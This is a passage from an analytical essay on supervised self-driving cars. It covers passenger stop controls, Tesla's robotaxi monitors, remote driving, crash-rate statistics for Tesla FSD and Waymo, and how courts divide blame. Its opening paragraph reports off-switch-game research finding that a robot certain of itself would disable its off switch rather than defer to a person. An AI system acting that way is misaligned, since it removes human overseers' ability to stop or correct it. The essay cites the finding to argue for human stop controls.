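The theory thus doesn't settle the matter against riders. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that when a person knows something the robot doesn't, the robot may choose a course that the person can see is disastrous. This happens in a silent failure. The car has not detected the cyclist, so its software may be nearly certain that the road is clear, and in the off-switch game a robot that is certain has no reason to defer to a fallible person. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the game and similarly finds that a robot without uncertainty will disable its off switch when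 the person is fallible. A company should therefore decide in advance when a rider can stop the car, based on how often cars and riders have been wrong rather than on how confident the car is at the time.

Riders sometimes see a problem that the car handles badly. In August 2026, a passenger in Austin filmed a Tesla robotaxi creeping towards a row of plastic posts, backing up, creeping forward again and then driving through them (TechRadar's *Tesla’s Robotaxi gets caught crashing through bollards*). The car was moving slowly and had hesitated for some time, so a passenger with a brake could probably have stopped it.

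Companies also rely on riders to notice some problems. Zoox asks them to be observant throughout the trip and report close calls. Tesla's *Get Support With Robotaxi* tells riders to tap "Pull Over" if the car is still moving after a collision. That instruction makes sense only if the car may fail to detect a collision.

Consent is a reason to let passengers stop a taxi even if doing so doesn't prevent crashes. People who get into a taxi have not agreed to stay in it whatever happens, and should be able to get out if they feel ill or the car goes the wrong way. Being able to stop also affects trust. One of the Seoul passengers expected to be anxious without a button that could mechanically stop the taxi, and Straub described his group's guidance as giving passengers "a sense of agency" (Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium).

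For passengers to ride by consent, they need to be able to stop the car within a minute or so. A stop request is enough for this if the car reliably carries it out, so they don't need an emergency brake. Neither would help some riders, because passengers who are being threatened or harassed by people outside usually want the car to keep moving. Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves* reports that some passengers felt powerless after such incidents. Waymo's suggestions included calling the police and changing the destination.

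Letting a rider stop the car directly makes the most sense at low speed, where a needless stop does little harm and the car may have hesitated long enough for the rider to act. The Cybercab's door lever partly follows this principle, since it can make the car stop in its lane in town but may only make it pull over on a highway. A clearly marked button that did the same without opening the door would be better.

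### Tesla's monitors

When Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025, an employee sat in the front passenger seat of the Model Y to monitor the drive. Riders in the back had "Pull Over" and "Support" controls on their screen. The monitor had one additional control on the main touchscreen, marked "Stop in Lane", according to Not a Tesla App, a website for Tesla owners.

A monitor could therefore ask for a stop without waiting for the car to find a parking place, but couldn't steer round anything or accelerate out of danger. A touchscreen is also slower to use than a pedal, because a driving instructor can keep a foot over the brake while watching the road, whereas a monitor has to put a finger on the right part of a screen. If that takes an extra half-second, a car at 30 mph travels almost 7 metres further.

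The "Stop in Lane" button did work in at least one slow situation. In a video from the first weeks of the service, the monitor pressed it when the robotaxi seemed unable to handle a UPS truck parking in front of the car (Teslarati). Another robotaxi kept circling a car park while its monitor did nothing to fix the problem. The rider called support after the sixth loop, and the car made another lap before a second support agent stopped it (InsideEVs). The button could have stopped the car but couldn't have got it out of the car park, which may be why the monitor didn't use it.

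When Tesla later extended the service to San Francisco, it put people in the driver's seat, and by January 2026 at least one monitor in Austin was sitting there too. A monitor in that seat has the same controls as any safety driver, but the move did not solve the problem of keeping the monitor attentive.

That same month, some of Austin's monitors moved from the taxis into cars that followed them, Hurd reported. It is unclear what those monitors could do. Someone following two seconds behind sees mainly the back of the taxi, and may learn about a pedestrian in front of it only when its brake lights come on. Even with a remote stop button, they would often be too late. They could help a stranded rider or move a stopped car, which is useful but isn't the kind of supervision a driving instructor provides.

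Hurd credits a change in the software for Tesla's greater confidence. Some errors used to make the system shut down and warn the driver to take over immediately. The newer version keeps trying to recover by itself, which is necessary in a car with no driver. But a person who is still in the driver's seat may no longer get that warning.

### Driving from a distance

In principle, a remote operator who can steer and brake has more control than a rider. But at least two Tesla robotaxis have crashed while a remote operator was driving, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. In July 2025, a monitor in Austin asked for help, and the operator took over, increased the car's speed, drove it up a kerb and hit a metal fence. In January 2026, another operator drove a robotaxi into a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph. Neither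 car had passengers.

Engadget reports that a monitor was behind the wheel in both crashes. In July 2025, monitors on public rides sat in the passenger seat, so Engadget may have used the phrase loosely. If the monitors did have access to the pedals, each car had two people who could brake, and neither prevented the crash, possibly because each expected the other to act.

Delay makes remote driving harder at any speed. The camera's picture has to reach the operator, and the operator's command has to travel back to the car. If this takes half a second, on top of the operator's reaction time, a car going 9 mph travels 2 metres during the delay, which is twice the distance it needs to stop when braking hard. At 30 mph it travels almost 7 metres, and at 67 mph it travels 15.

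Steering also becomes less accurate, because the operator is correcting for a position the car has already left. If the car is heading towards a kerb at 10 degrees, those 2 metres bring it about 35 centimetres closer. An operator who turns the wheel and sees no response may turn it further, then have to steer back when both commands take effect. Driving slowly reduces these errors but doesn't remove them, especially in a narrow gap between barriers.

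The operator also has less information than someone in the car. Cameras may not show what is right beside a wheel, and a flat picture makes it harder to judge how far away a fence is. The operator can't feel the car tilt as a tyre climbs the kerb. Unless they were already watching that car, they also haven't seen how the problem began.

Other robotaxi companies mostly avoid these difficulties by having their remote staff advise the software instead of driving the car, as Engadget notes. A stationary car can wait ten seconds for advice without hitting anything, and it can wait longer if the connection fails. In Dallas, the rider's call to support broke off within seconds while the taxi was still on the highway. If a remote driver's connection fails in the same way, the software that the person took over from has to stop the car.

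## Whether supervised cars crash less

Takeover experiments measure how people respond after a car makes a mistake. Crash records also reflect how often cars make mistakes, so they are the best evidence on whether supervised self-driving works, but they are hard to interpret.

### What a supervised crash rate measures

A supervised car's crash rate measures the car and the person together. Suppose a car has one serious crash every 6 million miles with its owner watching. It might do equally well with the owner asleep, or it might crash every 60,000 miles by itself, with the owner preventing 99 of every 100 crashes. The supervised crash rate is the same in both cases, but in the second case the car becomes very dangerous once its owner stops watching.

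Telling these cases apart requires three crash rates: a human driving alone, the car driving alone, and both together. If the pair crashes less than the human alone, people are safer using the system than driving by hand. If the pair crashes less than the car alone, the supervisor is preventing crashes. All three rates would need to cover similar cars, similar conditions and the same kinds of crash.

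| Cars | Human alone | Car alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 cars that people own | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tesla robotaxis | Estimates only | Yes, since January 2026 | Yes, but over few miles |
| Waymo robotaxis | Estimates from other drivers in the same cities | Yes | Only from test drives, with older software |

Crash records for owners' Level 2 cars can show whether using the system is safer than driving by hand, but not how many crashes the owner prevents, because nobody runs the same cars unsupervised for comparison. Waymo used simulations of what its cars would have done alone to estimate that its safety drivers more than halved the rate of contacts in 2019.

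### Separating the emergency brake from the steering

Most cars that can steer themselves also have automatic emergency braking, which brakes when a crash is imminent even if a person is driving. If researchers compare these cars with older ones that have neither feature, they credit supervised driving for crashes that the emergency brake prevented.

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a sister organisation of IIHS, avoided this by comparing insurance claims for 2017–19 Nissan Rogues with different equipment. CleanTechnica (2024) reports that claims for damage to other people's vehicles were 8% lower for Rogues with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking. There was no further reduction with adaptive cruise control or with ProPILOT Assist, which adds lane centring (continuous steering to keep the car in the middle of its lane).

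Supervised systems might be expected to reduce crashes. According to CleanTechnica, drivers using adaptive cruise control leave longer gaps and change lanes less, and lane centring could keep a car from drifting. But insurance claims might not reveal such an effect. HLDI's data come from insurers of 85% of private passenger vehicles in the United States, but they don't show the type of road or whether the system was on, according to Automotive Fleet. If drivers used a system for a fifth of their miles and it prevented a fifth of the crashes on those miles, total crashes would fall by only about 4%.

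Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, looked for an effect that the claims might have hidden. She used police reports from 17 states on crashes of the same Nissans and of 2013–17 BMWs. She counted only the rear-end and lane-departure crashes that partial automation might prevent, and also looked at motorways and similar roads separately. According to Automotive Dive, BMWs with partial automation crashed no less often than BMWs with only lane departure prevention, which steers briefly when the car starts to leave its lane. Nissans with ProPILOT Assist did have lower crash rates on motorways. But Cicchino also couldn't tell whether the system was on, and people who pay for it may drive differently from those who don't. IIHS concluded that there was little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes.

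These systems are about a decade old and did much less than today's, so the results aren't conclusive evidence of what current cars can do. But the method has the advantage of counting all the miles each car drives, so a system doesn't look safer just because drivers switch it off when the road gets difficult.

### Tesla's ninefold claim

Tesla publishes the largest body of crash data on a current supervised system. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system that attempts whole trips, including turns and city junctions. Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km* gives the company's October 2026 figures for North America: 1,579 major collisions in 9.48 billion miles over 12 months. Tesla counts a collision as major if it sets off an airbag or another single-use restraint.

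| Who is driving | Miles per major collision | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Average American driver, Tesla's estimate | 660,164 | – |
| Person in a Tesla without active safety features | 845,915 | 1.3 times |
| Person in a Tesla with active safety features | 2,031,221 | 2.4 times |
| FSD with a person supervising | 6,006,200 | 3.0 times |

Tesla advertises nine times fewer major collisions with FSD than the American average. The table splits this into three factors (1.3 × 2.4 × 3.0 is about 9). Only the last factor, 3.0, compares FSD with driving a similar Tesla by hand. The middle factor includes the effects of both automatic emergency braking and the cars' age, because the Teslas without such features were built before 2014.

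Vehicle age also complicates the comparison with the national average. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman points out that Tesla is comparing its cars with vehicles more than 12 years old, and he dismisses Tesla's November 2025 claims as "marketing puffery". The crash definitions differ too. Tesla estimates the national rate from crashes in which at least one vehicle needed towing, including some that set off no airbag. Including those crashes makes average drivers look worse than they are, while missing crashes that nobody reported to the police makes them look better.

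Tesla calls the comparison within its own fleet the most direct, and it is the more informative one. But FSD may not account for all of the threefold difference.

### Which crashes count

Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before it. This rule is reasonable because it includes crashes where the driver grabs the wheel just before impact. But it would exclude a crash where the driver took over in time to avoid one obstacle and then lost control 10 seconds later. In the Leeds simulator, drivers' steering took up to 40 seconds to settle after a takeover, and a crash more than five seconds after the takeover would count as manual driving.

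Tesla's measure can also miss collisions with pedestrians. It counts a minor collision if the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds, but a 2,000 kg car that hits an 80 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h slows by only about 2 km/h. A fatal crash could therefore go uncounted unless it also set off an airbag or similar device. The same gap affects manual driving, so it distorts the comparison only if FSD hits pedestrians more or less often than people do. The figures can't show whether it does.

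### How easier roads flatter the system

Drivers use FSD more on highways, where crashes are rarer. Tesla's *Article 39*, evidence the company submitted to European regulators, lets readers correct for this. It covers January to October 2025 and compares FSD on Tesla's newest computer with manual driving in all Teslas with active safety features.

| Road | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | Major collisions per million miles, FSD | Major collisions per million miles, manual |
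|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Main through road | 11% | 10% | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Busy town street | 22% | 33% | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| Local street | 4% | 11% | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| All roads | 100% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.51 |

Imagine that FSD did nothing for safety, so that its collision rate on each kind of road was the same as for manual driving. With 63% of its miles on highways, its overall rate would be

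0.63 × 0.21 + 0.11 × 0.46 + 0.22 × 0.76 + 0.04 × 1.00 ≈ 0.39

collisions per million miles, compared with 0.51 for manual driving. A useless system would therefore appear to prevent more than a fifth of major collisions.

FSD's actual rate is 0.20 collisions per million miles, 61% below manual driving. If FSD had kept its own rate on each kind of road but covered the same mix of roads as manual drivers, its overall rate would have been 0.26, or 48% below manual driving. Road type therefore explains only part of FSD's advantage.

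Other differences may explain some of the rest. Tesla says it could not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the scene, and that its results don't establish cause and effect. A driver who sees sleet or a chaotic junction ahead may switch FSD off, and any crash that follows usually counts as a manual-driving crash. If a tenth of manual miles were ten times as dangerous as the others, and drivers never used FSD on them, FSD would appear to prevent 47% of collisions even if it had no effect on safety. That assumption is extreme, since at least some drivers leave FSD on in glare and fog, but it shows that a small share of dangerous miles can greatly skew the comparison.

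Early European results, like the American ones, show fewer collisions with FSD. According to EVWire, they cover about 70,000 FSD users in five countries between April and August 2026. Webull, relaying a Reuters report, gives 12 collisions with FSD and 627 in manually driven Teslas, which Tesla calculates as 4.1 times fewer per kilometre with FSD. Because there were only 12 FSD collisions, random variation alone means the true figure could be roughly 2 to 8 times fewer. The difference may also partly reflect when drivers chose to use the system.

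### What the regulator's reports add

NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes involving driver assistance, so there is a record apart from Tesla's own safety page. In *Tesla's record month*, Lambert (2026) counts 236 such crashes for July 2026, more than in any earlier month. Four were fatal, and the public had not known that Autopilot or FSD was involved. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported further deaths in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* and questioned how much the public can learn from such heavily redacted records.

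Without mileage, these counts don't give a crash rate. Tesla's annual total is about 790 million FSD miles a month, and four fatal crashes in that distance would be one every 200 million miles, compared with Templeton's figure of about one death every 80 million miles for ordinary drivers. But with only four crashes, the true rate could easily be as high as one every 77 million miles. The reports also include Autopilot, whose miles are not in Tesla's total, and a report that the system was on doesn't mean it caused the crash.

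Tesla driver-assistance crashes in which airbags deployed rose to 950 in the first nine months of 2026, about 171% more than a year earlier, according to the newsletter Motorhead's count of NHTSA reports. Motorhead argues that FSD is becoming less safe, but FSD mileage grew by about 160% between Tesla's reports of November 2025 and October 2026, and the share of miles driven off highways rose from 36% to 42%. If FSD's crash rates on and off highways had stayed at their 2025 levels, those two changes alone would have increased its crashes by about 177%.

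The periods don't match exactly, but the count gives little reason to think that FSD got worse. Tesla's own figure improved over the same time. Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025) gives 5.1 million miles per major collision the previous November, compared with 6.0 million now.

### Crashes in glare and fog

NHTSA's investigations are stronger evidence against FSD than the crash totals because they show how supervision can fail. In October 2024, the agency began examining crashes in which sun glare, fog or airborne dust impaired the cameras, the only sensors FSD uses to monitor the road. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect that its cameras were impaired, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the collision.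 Tesla's responses revealed more such crashes, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

These silent failures happen in conditions that can also make it hard for the driver to see, since low sun that blinds a camera may dazzle the driver too. Such conditions may account for only a small share of miles, so FSD could perform badly in them and still have a good average.

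Tesla has developed an update, but by its own analysis the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* describes this as the step that typically precedes a recall.

NHTSA opened another investigation in October 2025, after reports that FSD had run red lights and driven on the wrong side of the road. Ott writes in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* that the agency had 62 complaints by December, and that many drivers who had crashed said the car gave no warning before it behaved erratically. We can't tell from complaints how common an error is, but a driver has very little time to correct a car that turns into oncoming traffic.

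The visibility investigation also casts some doubt on Tesla's crash counts. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes that happened with FSD on, and the agency thinks this may have led to under-reporting for part of the period. The figures in the road table are probably more reliable, because Tesla spent several months checking them with RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority.

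### Two readings of the Tesla record

On a favourable reading, drivers and FSD work well together, despite the laboratory findings on inattention. FSD mileage grew about 4.5 times from 2024 to 2025, while major collisions per mile fell by around 40% on each kind of road except highways. If drivers were growing complacent, the software was improving fast enough to make up for it. Hidden differences in driving conditions are also unlikely to mask a large increase in risk. For FSD to double the risk on a given kind of road and still show 48% fewer collisions, manual miles would have to be almost four times as dangerous for other reasons.

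A sceptic can reply that the same figures don't rule out FSD having no benefit. Drivers use FSD on the easier miles, the cars running it are newer than many of those in the manual group, and the older systems that IIHS studied showed little benefit when researchers counted all of a car's miles. On highways, where supervisors have the least to do, FSD's rate of major collisions rose by 17% in 2025. That could be chance, since the data fit anything from a 21% fall to a 75% rise. Tesla says manual driving on highways also got worse, by 4.6%, but that figure comes from a statistical model, and the raw manual rate fell by 0.8%.

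Both readings are compatible with the conclusion that supervised Teslas probably don't crash much more often than similar Teslas driven by hand. They may well crash less often, but nobody has established by how much. Even Tesla credits its low collision rates partly to the driver's ability to take over and to its driver monitoring. A low crash rate for the car and driver together therefore can't show that the car is ready to drive alone.

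### Robotaxis with and without a monitor

Tesla's robotaxis have run both with and without an employee on board, so comparing the two could in principle show what the employee contributes. Tesla launched its Austin service with monitors and reported 14 crashes to NHTSA from the first eight months, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Fortune (2026) puts the distance driven at about 800,000 miles. Motorhead counts 24 crashes involving the driverless cars in nearly 2 million miles up to September 2026.

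The next table compares these with Waymo's published driverless record. The number of Waymo crashes is estimated from the company's statement that it had 82%, or 357, fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed than human drivers would have had. The ranges account only for random variation.

| Service | Miles | What counts as a crash | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla with monitors | About 800,000 | Any crash reported to NHTSA (14) | 57,000 (34,000 to 105,000) |
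| Tesla, driverless | Nearly 2 million | Any crash reported to NHTSA (24) | 83,000 (56,000 to 130,000) |
| Waymo, driverless | 271 million | An airbag deploys in any vehicle (about 78) | 3.5 million (2.8 to 4.4 million) |

The gap between Tesla and Waymo in the last column is mostly meaningless. Tesla's reports include minor contacts, and some incidents were plainly other people's fault. EVWire describes two driverless incidents in which another driver caused a collision while the Tesla was stationary. Even if both companies counted the same kinds of crashes, their cars differ in software, sensors, cities and experience, so the gap would not measure a monitor's effect.

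Comparing Tesla's cars with and without monitors removes some of these problems. The driverless cars did slightly better, but the ranges overlap so much that monitors could have prevented a fair number of crashes or none. Tesla also changed its software and expanded to new cities between the two periods, and it presumably removed monitors first where it thought the cars drove best. Even a reliable result would be weak evidence about safety drivers with a wheel and pedals, because a monitor in the passenger seat could do little more than stop the car.

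A fair test would assign monitors at random to cars running the same software in the same area. If driverless cars crashed about once every 83,000 miles, roughly 4 million miles with monitors and 4 million without would probably be enough to show whether monitors halve the rate. Tesla's fleet could now cover that distance within months.

Tesla's own figures for its driverless cars are more favourable. According to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla*, the company reports 3.1 million miles up to 18 October 2026 with no injuries and no airbag deployments. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes and 4.1 airbag deployments over that distance. If the cars were only as safe as human drivers, the chance of no airbag deployments would be about 1 in 60.

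But according to Motorhead, NHTSA's reports include a driverless crash that put someone in hospital, so Tesla's count of zero injuries may be incomplete. One injury crash where human drivers would have had nine would still be a good result, but the discrepancy raises doubts about Tesla's counting. So does the company's wording. In July, Tesla claimed 380,000 unsupervised miles without a "notable" incident (Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*), and Tesla itself decides which incidents are notable.

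Crash counts also leave out dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a petition, supported by three videos, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed past schools. The agency opened a review in October and lists no crashes.

### Waymo without anyone at the wheel

Waymo's much longer record is better evidence that a car can be safe without an onboard supervisor. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271 million miles with no driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in those places. The reported difference is 55 crashes, which implies that Waymo's cars had about three and human drivers would have had 58.

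Waymo calculated these figures itself, and the human benchmark is an estimate. The average driver is also a low bar, because the average includes people who are drunk or exhausted and people in old cars without emergency braking. A sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Still, the difference between 3 and 58 is too large to be chance, and the benchmark would have to be almost 20 times too high to erase it. Waymo also counts its crashes regardless of fault, and owners can't improve its record by taking over on the difficult miles.

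Waymo's cars compare well with supervised Teslas. Away from highways, FSD had one major collision every 2.9 million miles in 2025, while Waymo had a crash with an airbag deployment about every 3.5 million miles, and Waymo's figure also counts airbags in the other vehicle. This suggests that a car can reach a crash rate like that of supervised FSD without anyone in the driver's seat, but it doesn't show that Waymo's cars are safer, because the cities and the traffic differ.

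Even driverless Waymos probably get some human help, since most robotaxi companies have remote staff who advise the software. Motorhead found that none of the more than 2,700 reports Waymo and Zoox have filed since 2021 described a remote operator driving at the time of a crash. Waymo's crash rate is therefore the closest thing to a record of a car driving alone, but remote advice may have prevented some crashes or caused others.

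## Who is answerable when the supervisor fails to act

Crash rates don't show who should pay or stand trial when a supervised car hits someone. The person in the driver's seat is the obvious candidate because they had a duty to watch the road and a working brake, but blaming them is fair only if they could have prevented the crash. When the car fails without warning, even an attentive driver sometimes has too little time to react.

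Judges faced a similar problem with driving lessons long before cars could steer themselves. They had to divide the blame between a learner who made a mistake and a supervisor who failed to prevent the crash.

### Dividing the blame for a learner's mistake

The leading English case dates from 1971. Eric Nettleship was teaching a friend, Lavinia Weston, to drive in her husband's car, after checking that the insurance would cover him. On the third lesson she panicked during a slow left turn. Nettleship was working the gears and the handbrake while she steered, according to LawTeacher's *Nettleship v Weston 1971* (2018), a summary for law students. He pulled the handbrake and tried to straighten the wheel, but was too late (E-lawresources case summary). The car mounted the pavement and hit a lamp post, fracturing Nettleship's knee.

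Weston argued that Nettleship had known she was a beginner and couldn't expect an experienced driver's skill from her. The Court of Appeal disagreed and held her to the same standard as any competent driver. Lord Denning added in *Nettleship v Weston* that a passenger who knows of a risk, and even accepts it, can still sue unless he has agreed to give up his claim. But the court also held Nettleship jointly responsible because he had partial control of the car, and it halved his damages.

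The equal split applied to Nettleship's own injuries, so it doesn't determine what he would have owed a pedestrian. Denning didn't think Weston was morally at fault, but he reasoned that the loss should fall on her as the insured driver, because Parliament had made drivers carry insurance so that injured people would be compensated.

In *Imbree v McNeilly* (2008), the High Court of Australia examined more closely what a supervisor can do. Paul Imbree had let a 16-year-old without a learner's permit drive a four-wheel-drive car on a gravel road in the Northern Territory. The boy swerved round a piece of tyre. Imbree yelled at him to brake, but he turned sharply back and accelerated, and the car rolled. Imbree lost the use of his arms and legs.

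An earlier Australian case had allowed an inexperienced driver to owe a lower standard of care to a supervisor who knew of the inexperience. In Imbree's case, four judges in the lower courts tried to separate inexperience from carelessness and reached four different results. The High Court dropped the lower standard. It reasoned that if a supervisor could have prevented the crash, a judge could reduce his damages for failing to look after his own safety. If he couldn't have prevented it, his supervising was no reason to expect less care from the driver.

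That reasoning depends on what the supervisor can physically do. Three of the judges pointed out that, without dual controls, only the learner operates the car, however good the supervision. Estimates of Imbree's share of the blame still varied. The trial judge put it at 30%, two appeal judges at two-thirds and another appeal judge at one-half. The High Court later set the appeal decision aside.

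Criminal law doesn't always make the same allowance. Under the Northern Territory's rules at the time, the licensed driver beside a learner was liable for the learner's driving offences as if he had been driving, even if the car had no second brake.

British driving examiners, by contrast, often have a second brake, and they physically step in on 1 test in 8. Yet DVSA tells them that they are neither legally in charge of the car nor supervising the candidate, because a candidate doesn't need a supervisor during a test.

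In *Hinkson v Holder* (1990), heard by the Divisional Court in Barbados, a driving instructor had lent a pupil his new van for a driving test after telling him he wasn't ready to take it. The pupil reversed into some poles while an official inspector, rather than the instructor, was directing him. The instructor sued for $400 in repairs and $400 in lost earnings, but the court rejected his claim. It held that he had accepted the risk by letting someone he knew to be unready use his van, and that telling the pupil not to hit it had not changed that.

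These cases apply only in part to automated cars, because software can't pay damages or go to prison. The learner's share of the blame, which Weston bore, has to go to the company that made the system or to the person supervising it. If the supervisor takes all of it, they answer for both the car's mistake and their own failure to correct it. The cases also count against a developer who asks for leniency because its software is still learning. Weston got no leniency on her third lesson, and a company that sends out a car it knows isn't ready resembles the instructor who lent the van.

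### Only the safety driver stood trial

After Uber's test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the company settled with members of the victim's family within two weeks. A year later, the county attorney reviewing the case found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. In 2020, a grand jury charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, endangerment, in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

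The case against the safety driver was substantial, since she had spent about a third of the trip looking down. Her lawyers said she was only listening to a television show on one phone and was reading work messages on another. If so, she was still not watching the road, but Uber would bear more of the blame for giving her something else to read. Because of her plea, no jury decided whether her lawyers' account was true.

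The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but it listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its drivers among the contributing factors. The driver had no say in Uber's decisions about staffing and emergency braking. To convict Uber, a prosecutor would have had to prove that those decisions were criminal, which is much harder than showing that one person was looking at a phone.

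### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how people may assign responsibility to a human who had only limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her metaphor, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her main examples are the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, after which public accounts focused more on the operators' errors than on the design of the systems they were using.

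Elish argues that the nearest human attracts blame out of proportion to the control they had, though she doesn't claim that the operators did nothing wrong. Her argument applies well to the drivers on Volvo's test track who saw the obstacle but expected the car to deal with it. On a public road, they would probably have been legally responsible for the whole crash.

It applies less well to someone who chooses to look away. The driver in Tempe had no choice over the car's software, but she could have put her phone down, and an attentive driver would probably have stopped in time. Someone who knowingly gives up the chance to intervene has chosen the risk, much as a drunk driver has, even if they can no longer react when the danger appears.

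If the maker of a self-driving car knows that many drivers will use their phones while supervising it, the maker can foresee crashes that a better monitoring system would prevent. It can therefore owe damages even when the driver deserves punishment.

Another objection is that people may watch even less if the law stops holding them responsible. Drivers in simulators seem to take over slightly sooner when watching the road is their job. But Google's volunteers looked away despite signing a promise to watch, so a written duty has only a limited effect. Nobody has measured how much the threat of prosecution makes people watch more closely. If a car still needs someone to catch its errors, removing the duty without improving the car would be reckless.

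### One-third of the blame for Tesla

An American jury divided the blame between the driver and Tesla in *Benavides v. Tesla*. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot in his Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone. He drove through an intersection at about 62 mph while bending down to look for the phone, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

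In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists compensation of $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. These sums are Tesla's 33% share of about $129 million in compensation. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

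McGee's failure had little to do with slow reactions. A car braking hard from 62 mph stops in about 48 metres, and a driver who was looking ahead would have seen the stop sign. The plaintiffs instead argued that Tesla should have made it harder for him to stop paying attention, or protected others when he did. They named three missing features:

- software that blocked Autopilot on roads like the one where he crashed;
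- a camera that checked whether he was watching;
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane.

In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), business groups supporting Tesla reply that none of these was standard in 2019. Florida law judges a design by what was technically possible when the maker built the product. The groups also argue that McGee was overriding the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator, and that no car of the time would have prevented the crash. They add that braking for objects beside the road could have made cars stop unnecessarily and get hit from behind.

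The last point is a real trade-off. The argument about what was available in 2019 is weaker for the other two features, because Cadillac had been selling Super Cruise since 2017 with a camera that monitored the driver and a map that limited the system to certain highways. That doesn't make either feature standard, but it shows that both were possible. It is less certain that they would have saved Benavides Leon. McGee might have bent down for his phone even without Autopilot, though a driver who knows that nothing else is steering has a strong reason not to.

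Tesla has a better defence in the business groups' claim that McGee's foot on the accelerator overrode the software that might have braked. An instructor's brake, by contrast, can usually overcome a learner's foot on the accelerator. But a car whose software always overrode the driver would also be dangerous, because a driver sometimes needs to accelerate away from a threat that the car hasn't detected.

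U.S. District Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment, and stresses that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. Electrek reports that Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive award to three times the compensation. That limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million.

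The victims' side answered in September that the jury had heard enough to conclude that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, more than seven years after the crash, Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict and blaming McGee's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

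How courts divide damages also affects what carmakers build. Suppose better driver monitoring would prevent one $10 million crash for every 100,000 cars sold, making it worth $100 per car to society. If drivers always paid all the damages, the maker would save nothing by installing it. A maker that expects to pay a third of the damages would save only about $33 per car, so it would still lose money by installing a $50 camera.

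With punitive damages included, the jury's verdict would require Tesla to pay almost twice the total harm that the jury assessed. That may make up for victims who never sue, or, as the business groups warn, it may discourage makers from offering useful features. One verdict isn't enough to tell which effect is larger, and the appeal could still remove the punitive award.

### Four ways to assign responsibility

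Legislators can decide how to divide responsibility instead of leaving it to juries. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects a "user-in-charge", someone who could drive but has properly handed the driving to an authorised system. Some American states put responsibility for driverless services on a company. *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (2023), by Koopman and the law professor William Widen, proposes rules for cars in which people and software share the driving. A "computer driver" would owe the same duty of care as a human one, and the manufacturer would be responsible for the computer driver's negligence.

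| Approach | What it assumes about takeovers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driver responsible at Level 2 | The person can watch throughout and correct errors without a warning | The usual rule, though a court may make the maker share the damages |
| User-in-charge protection | The person can respond to a warning, but need not catch silent failures | Passed in 2024; the government planned to have it fully in force in the second half of 2027 |
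| Company responsible for a driverless service | No rider needs to take over | In force in some American states, including Texas |
| Duty of care on the computer driver | The person needs time after a warning, and the car must help keep a supervisor attentive | A proposal |

The Level 2 rule is clear and gives drivers a reason to watch. But it demands the most of them when the system fails without warning, which is when they perform worst. It also treats a driver who looked up too late from a film much like one who was watching but had only half a second to act, unless a prosecutor or jury chooses to distinguish them.

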